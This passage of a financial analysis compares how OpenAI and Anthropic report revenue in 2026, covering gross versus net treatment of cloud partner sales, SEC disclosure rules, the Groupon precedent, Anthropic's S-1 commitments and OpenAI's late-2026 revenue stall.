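The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers the purchase or sale of any security, listed or not. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and statements that mislead because they omit one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, as most would with a $20 billion difference in annualized revenue. A claim under Rule 10b-5, unlike one under Section 11, requires proof that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless.

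The SEC has already applied these antifraud rules to recurring revenue at a private company. In 2021 it charged Manish Lachwani, a founder of the software-testing company HeadSpin, with inflating the company's revenue figures while raising money and creating fake invoices to hide the inflation. Lachwani later pleaded guilty to criminal fraud charges. No one has reported invented sales at OpenAI, and none of the outlets covering the revenue gap in October accused the company of breaking those rules.

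The rules would treat the higher figure differently depending on who stated it. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. If an investor calculated the figure after hearing Friar's growth rate, as The Information reported, the figure was the investor's statement, and the growth rate was about right. If OpenAI supplied a gross figure and explained the method, investors had what they needed to interpret it.

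A gross figure given without explanation would be harder to defend, because investors could mistake it for OpenAI's usual measure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure at an investor event, but did not say how the company described it. OpenAI gave its backers documents with the lower figure while it was negotiating the October funding round, so investors in those talks could see it before buying.

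### What cloud partners keep from Anthropic's sales

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. Reuters reported on the draft in September. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November.

Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The company says it is the principal in sales through cloud partners and reports them gross. Amazon and Google's share of its sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, 龙 reports.

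Reuters estimated that the two partners kept about 16% of those sales in 2025. The sales made up 47% of Anthropic's total, so net reporting would have lowered the total by about 8%, to $4.23 billion.

The filing supports that estimate. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026), fees paid to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025. Anthropic's entire budget for sales, marketing and partnerships in 2024 was $43 million, so the 2025 fees must have been between $341 million and $384 million, or 7.4% to 8.4% of revenue.

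Net reporting would make a bigger difference in 2026. Fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025, when the whole budget was $120 million, and the first half of 2026. The fees were therefore $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion, about 17% of the $16.3 billion in revenue. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of that revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), or about $7.8 billion. If all the fees were for those sales, partners received about 35 cents of each dollar, more than twice their share in 2025.

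The reason for the increase is unclear. Anthropic told investors that these costs can vary with the terms of its partner agreements and the cost of delivering its service, so partners may have negotiated a larger cut or begun charging for some of the computing. Some of the money may also have gone to resellers or consulting firms, in which case switching cloud sales to net reporting would lower revenue by less than 17%. Anthropic did not respond when Haranas asked about the fees. The source who told Axios that net reporting would lower revenue by 6% to 10% may have been using older accounts.

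The April dispute between the two companies is closer on the new numbers than it looked from the 2025 accounts. Subtracting a 17% cut for partners reduces Anthropic's annualized revenue from $30 billion to about $25 billion, level with OpenAI's. That cut would be about $5 billion, less than Dresser's estimate of $8 billion but much more than the $2.3 billion implied by the 2025 accounts. Anthropic was clearly ahead in the second quarter with or without the deduction. Its revenue was $11.555 billion, or about $9.6 billion after subtracting 17%, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

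The $18 billion gap between CNBC's $68 billion and the lower figure is 26% of CNBC's figure, well above even 17% and more than three times the 8% for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic makes almost half its sales through partners but keeps most of the money from them, while OpenAI has kept nothing from new Azure sales since April. If OpenAI recorded none of its partner sales, they would have to be only 26% of the gross total to explain the gap, but they were probably smaller.

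### Checking Anthropic's annualized revenue

Sacra takes Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the filing but estimates annualized revenue itself, at $80 billion as of the end of October. The known formula for Anthropic's annualized revenue also comes from outside analysts and reporters. If the company uses annualized revenue in its prospectus, it should define the term there under the 2020 guidance.

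An outsider can use quarterly accounts to test an annualized revenue figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July. Growth to $80 billion over the next three months is about 7% a month, which implies about $61 billion at the end of June and $75 billion at the end of September. Annualized revenue would then average about $67 billion over the third quarter, equivalent to $16.9 billion in quarterly sales. Anthropic reported $16.956 billion, so Sacra's estimate fits the accounts well.

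Those third-quarter results were missing from the October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rejected the suggestion that Anthropic was hiding them, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the standard an S-1 requires. The amendment added them a week later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss.

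The filing also shows that on 30 September Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion that it had not yet recognized as revenue, only about 17% of its $80 billion in annualized revenue. Subscriptions provided 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the rest came from customers who pay for what they use. The $80 billion therefore depends mostly on those customers continuing to buy at the same rate.

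### Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers

A prospectus also has to describe the large payments a company has promised to make. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, summarizes Reuters' finding from the confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, 113 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of that, or $414 billion, even if it canceled or used less.

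| Partner | Commitment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases tied to its chips) | About $161.2 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion |

Anthropic's customers have made no similar promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins.

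By November the total had risen to $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That total may cover more types of contract than the $518 billion, since it includes short-term commitments and leases that have not started. Sacra reports that $447.5 billion of it falls due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has signed contracts that it can afford only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. It has $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit, more than twice the $69.8 billion due in the next 12 months.

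### Groupon's change from gross to net revenue

Groupon, which sold online vouchers for discounts at local businesses, had to change its revenue accounting while preparing to go public in 2011. In its first registration statement, filed in June, Groupon reported 2010 revenue of $713.4 million. That figure was the full amount customers had paid for vouchers, including the part Groupon passed on to the businesses that honored them.

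After questions from SEC staff, Groupon filed an amendment in September that counted as revenue only what it kept after paying merchants. Reported revenue fell to $312.9 million for 2010, and from about $1.5 billion to $688 million for the first half of 2011. Groupon called this the correction of an error. Its losses stayed the same because it removed the payments to merchants from both revenue and costs. It continued to publish the amount customers spent as "gross billings". Groupon went public in November.

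The table compares how net reporting affects the three companies. The OpenAI row is based on the assumption that the higher figure was an accurate gross-up, which it probably was not.

| | Gross revenue | Net revenue | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.23 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $13.5 billion | About 17% |
| OpenAI, annualized, September 2026 | $68 billion | $50 billion | 26% |
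| Groupon, 2010 | $713 million | $313 million | 56% |

Unlike Groupon, which had to restate official accounts that used the gross figure, OpenAI had issued no accounts containing the higher figure. Groupon's investors could also see both figures and the reason for the difference in the same document, while OpenAI's investors had to rely on conflicting statements from unnamed people.

### What OpenAI has filed and what remains unpublished

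OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but had not decided when to list, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). It made the announcement under Rule 135, which lets a company publish a short notice of a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell shares.

Until a company's registration statement is public, US law restricts what the company may say publicly, to keep it from stirring up interest in its shares. This may be one reason OpenAI declined to comment on its revenue in October. It can't be the whole explanation, because Friar confirmed the figure of about $50 billion on the record in November.

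The draft remains confidential, as do OpenAI's stated policy on partner sales, its definition of annualized revenue and its terms with Amazon and Google. OpenAI has not published its audited accounts either.

A company's contract terms sometimes appear first in another company's filings. Smalera (2026) noted in June, in *Anthropic's S-1*, that SpaceX's prospectus had made public Anthropic's contract to rent computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month. Microsoft and Amazon could disclose how much customers pay them for OpenAI's models, but they are so large that they may not have to report those sales separately.

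The draft prospectus, if published, would show whether OpenAI reports partner sales gross or net, but it might not explain the $18 billion gap. If OpenAI is an agent in those sales, it would report only its own share and might never learn exactly what Microsoft charged. It could choose to disclose the total, as Groupon did with gross billings. The SEC's questions might also help explain the gap, since the agency publishes its correspondence with a company after reviewing its filing.

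## What OpenAI's results showed from October to December 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. But annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as at the end of September.

### Third-quarter revenue

OpenAI gave investors the results on a call on 10 November. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the speakers included Brockman, Friar and Thibault Sottiaux, a product leader. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, and The Straits Times reports that it was nearly three times that of a year earlier.

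Business customers provided much of the growth. Brockman said the enterprise business doubled during the quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese-language account that draws on The Wall Street Journal and The Information. OpenAI had expected enterprise to pass half of revenue only at the end of the year, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

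OpenAI had cut the prices of its newest models and put more money into Codex, its coding tool, while dropping other projects, including a video app. 金融界 reports that some companies switched to OpenAI because they wanted something cheaper than Claude. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the one billion OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

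Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the same quarter, after growing 144% in the previous one. OpenAI therefore grew about as fast as Anthropic for the first time in 2026, though from a smaller base. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion and Anthropic's by $5.4 billion.

### Why quarterly revenue grew more slowly than annualized revenue

Annualized revenue grew 77% over the third quarter, more than quarterly revenue did, because the quarterly total includes weaker sales from July and August.

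OpenAI does not publish monthly sales. The amounts in the table are invented, but they add up to the reported revenue for each quarter and agree with Brockman's statement that annualized revenue rose more than 20% in July.

| Month in 2026 | Sales | Sales times 12 |
|---|---|---|
| April | $2.1 billion | $25 billion |
| May | $2.3 billion | $28 billion |
| June | $2.3 billion | $28 billion |
| **Second quarter** | **$6.7 billion** | |
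| July | $2.8 billion | $34 billion |
| August | $3.1 billion | $37 billion |
| September | $4.1 billion | $49 billion |
| **Third quarter** | **$10.0 billion** | |

September's sales were 78% above June's, while the quarter's sales were 49% above the previous quarter's. A jump in September is plausible because OpenAI released GPT-6 that month. Users liked it and sales rose sharply, according to 东方财富网's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Journal's December report.

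The same arithmetic will make OpenAI's results look better in the fourth quarter. If sales stay at $4.1 billion a month from October to December, quarterly revenue will be $12.3 billion, 23% more than in the third quarter, even though annualized revenue has not grown. The stall would not show up in quarterly results until the first quarter of 2027.

### Losses of $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion

Reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. The Journal, which saw documents on the results, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Landymore puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion without breaking it down.

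The difference is almost certainly stock-based compensation, which is employee pay in shares instead of cash. According to 金融界, the adjusted loss leaves out this cost, which rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Adding it to $10.9 billion gives $13.5 billion.

Companies often leave out stock pay because granting it uses no cash. But it is a cost to shareholders, whose stakes shrink as employees receive new shares, and GAAP requires companies to count it as an expense. The larger figure is therefore closer to what OpenAI would report in a prospectus.

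Some coverage does not distinguish between the two loss figures. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, called the $10.9 billion simply "operating losses" in November, then three weeks later gave $13.5 billion for the same quarter, although the loss had not grown.

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its costs before stock pay rose by about $4 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Revenue grew twice as fast as costs in percentage terms, but the total loss still increased because costs started out much larger. With stock pay included, the third-quarter loss was $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

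The choice of measure also affects comparisons with Anthropic. Dina reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
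| Operating result | −$13.5 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is about $13 billion on either measure. It looks smaller if a reader of the November coverage compares OpenAI's $10.9 billion with Anthropic's $567 million, as some might. Unlike the revenue comparison, this one is the same under gross and net reporting.

An operating loss also differs from cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash payments exceed its receipts. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, The Information reported in early December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned. That is an average of about $11 billion a quarter.

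A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that pace. But the pace is likely to rise. 东方财富网 puts OpenAI's computing commitments through the end of the decade at about $750 billion, up from about $600 billion reported in the spring. If all of it came due between 2027 and 2030, it would average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's annualized revenue.

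### The stall in October and November

Citing unnamed people, the Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. The September figure is better supported because Friar had confirmed it publicly, including in an interview with the technology journalist Deirdre Bosa.

"Roughly unchanged" could mean a small rise or fall. If annualized revenue went from $48 billion to $51 billion, for example, both figures would round to $50 billion, but sales would have grown 6% in two months. Even that would be a sharp slowdown from about 21% a month in the third quarter. The Journal's figures show no clear decline, so Landymore goes too far in describing OpenAI's projections as declining.

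The figure was nearly 20% below the outlook, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. That is consistent with the forecast of $70 billion or more for the end of December, since steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have brought annualized revenue to $62.6 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's internal plan therefore seems to have roughly matched the forecast it gave investors in October.

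EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes the shortfall as "quarterly performance" running nearly 20% below projections. This is probably a misreading, because the quarter had a month left and both Forlini and 东方财富网 apply the 20% to annualized revenue.

The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, which followed GPT-6 and had a mixed reception. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. Forlini quotes one early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised OpenAI's feature for operating a computer.

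A few testers' opinions are weak evidence about billions of dollars in sales. A disappointing coding model could slow spending by software companies, which pay for what they use and can switch suppliers quickly. It explains less about consumer spending, because most consumers do not use ChatGPT to write software.

September may also have been an unusually good month. If customers used GPT-6 heavily when it came out and then used it less, annualizing September's usage would have overstated the sales OpenAI could sustain. Growth elsewhere in the business might then have only replaced the lost usage. OpenAI's price cuts may also have held revenue down.

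New competitors probably contributed little to OpenAI's two months without growth. Google released its Neon model in late November, and Amazon released Ergo in the first days of December. Both releases could have hurt OpenAI's sales in December, but they came too late to explain the lack of growth.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the impression that it was in trouble. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that annualized revenue from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter. In a statement to the Journal, a spokesman said that OpenAI was still in "the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". He added that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the company was finding significant new business in areas such as cybersecurity.

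The published parts of the reply contain no denial that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The growth in enterprise revenue happened before October, so it is not evidence against a report about October and November. OpenAI still grew rapidly over the year as a whole, since $50 billion is about two and a half times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February, and its annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion in August. Friar said in early December that it was $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

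Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online advertising, so the $2 billion figure is a better guide to ordinary business than the $3 billion figure, which is projected from a seasonal peak. At $2 billion, annualized advertising revenue had doubled in about three months but was still only 4% of OpenAI's total, and it would be only 6% at $3 billion.

Total annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November while advertising probably grew, so the rest of the business may have shrunk slightly. Any such decline is too small to be sure of, because the September and November totals are both rounded.

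OpenAI was also building more ways to sell ads. On the day of the investor call, it announced a test that lets companies manage their profiles in ChatGPT, including prices and stock levels. According to 金融界, it also introduced agents that answer customers' questions for US online retailers, which can pay to promote the agents. More than 90% of weekly users pay nothing, and ads let OpenAI earn money from those who may never subscribe.

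Cybersecurity is harder to assess because OpenAI gave no revenue figure for its cybersecurity products, which it sells under a program called Daybreak. 东方财富网 reports that OpenAI was preparing models made for cybersecurity and other new markets. These products could become important later, but they did not keep total sales growing in October and November.

### What December would need

To meet the $70 billion forecast, OpenAI's annualized revenue would have to rise 40% in December, nearly twice the average monthly growth rate of the third quarter. Monthly sales would have to grow from about $4.2 billion to about $5.8 billion. If it lasted, the $1 billion that Cyber Monday added to advertising would account for 5% of the $20 billion increase.

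OpenAI will therefore almost certainly miss the forecast unless it changes how it calculates the figure. It declined to tell Forlini what its method was.

OpenAI could still meet a less demanding target, its projection of about $35 billion in revenue for all of 2026, as reported by EconoTimes. It had $22.4 billion after three quarters and needed another $12.6 billion. Annualized revenue of $50 billion equals $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI could roughly meet the projection with no growth after September. Steady growth to $70 billion in annualized revenue would have produced about $37 billion for the year. The $35 billion projection may date from before the October forecast, or OpenAI may have been more cautious about the full year.

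### A stall is different from an accounting gap

The December report is easy to confuse with the October reports because they share several numbers. In the October reports, $70 billion and $50 billion were competing figures for September, and the gap between them did not reflect a fall in sales. In the December report, $70 billion was a forecast for the end of the year, and the $50 billion figure showed that sales had stopped growing toward it.

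Gross reporting would not have removed the stall. If OpenAI had included all partner sales in both September and November, both figures would have been higher, and growth between them would have depended on what customers bought.

Customers may still have increased their total spending on OpenAI's models by more than its annualized revenue shows. OpenAI receives nothing when a customer buys its models on Azure, so a customer who moved there from OpenAI's own service would lower OpenAI's revenue without spending any less. A move to Amazon would have a similar but probably smaller effect. But the Journal's sources attributed the stall to customers' spending, and no published figures show a large move to cloud partners.

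### The smaller funding round

OpenAI had reduced its funding plans before the stall became public. In early October it was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The Straits Times reports that by 10 November the valuation was $1.25 trillion and OpenAI had completed an initial $11 billion of the round. EconoTimes reports that the new maximum for the round was $20 billion.

The changes cut the amount by a third and the valuation by 11%, from $1.4 trillion. The new valuation was still 47% higher than the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised money earlier in the year. It was 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue, down from 28 times before the changes.

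OpenAI had difficulty finishing even the smaller round, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini and Landymore both cite. If the $11 billion counts toward the $20 billion, OpenAI still needed $9 billion. Forlini suggests that slower growth could be one reason. Investors may also have become more careful after October's conflicting revenue figures, or preferred to save their money for Anthropic's listing, but neither explanation is documented.

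OpenAI would not run short of cash right away if it failed to raise part of the $20 billion round. It already had several times that amount, and the full round would cover only about five months of spending at the projected 2026 rate. Trouble raising the money matters more as a sign of what investors will pay in later rounds, because OpenAI cannot meet its computing commitments with the money it has.

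### OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's listing

OpenAI will not list its shares until 2027. Asked on 15 September about moving the listing to that year, Altman replied, "I would say not 2026." EconoTimes reported that the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. A listing then would come after the fourth-quarter results, so investors could judge whether sales had started growing again.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised $81 billion, four times the size of OpenAI's reduced round and the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Landymore gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion and calls it slightly lower than expected. Some outsiders had predicted $2 trillion in October, but The Straits Times reported shortly before the listing that Anthropic's target was $1.4 trillion.

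Anthropic's shares fell below the offering price at one point, but by 3 December they were 45% above it, according to 东方财富网. With that gain, the company is worth about $2.2 trillion, calculated from its listing valuation.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reduced round | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, at its listing | $1.5 trillion | $80 billion | 19 |
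| Anthropic, 3 December | About $2.2 trillion | $80 billion | 27 |

The $80 billion figure is Sacra's estimate for the end of October and counts partner sales gross. If those sales were counted net, Anthropic's ratios would be about 23 at the listing and 33 in December. Either way, buyers at the listing paid less per dollar of sales for Anthropic than OpenAI was asking private investors to pay, although Anthropic was larger and lost far less money. That helps explain why OpenAI had trouble filling its round. The later rise in Anthropic's shares makes OpenAI's price look more reasonable and, Forlini notes, could help OpenAI's listing.

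### Share prices on 3 and 4 December

The Journal published its report on Thursday 3 December. By mid-afternoon in New York the next day, shares in OpenAI's suppliers CoreWeave and Nvidia were down 12% and 8%, Forlini reports. Both falls were larger than those on 8 October, when CoreWeave lost 8% and Nvidia 2.9%.

A bigger reaction would make sense, because a stall in sales affects OpenAI's ability to pay its suppliers more directly than a disagreement over how to count partner sales. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday, and the turmoil that followed also pushed down technology shares. If the ratio of Nvidia's fall to CoreWeave's had been the same as in October, Nvidia would have lost a little over 4%. The hearing might therefore account for nearly half of Nvidia's fall, and perhaps part of CoreWeave's, since CoreWeave rents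 out Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's shares barely moved on 4 December. Investors who feared that demand for AI was weakening everywhere would probably have sold those shares as well. John Belton of Gabelli Funds had argued after the missed targets in April that OpenAI was losing business to its competitors while the industry kept growing, and Anthropic's steady share price fits that argument.
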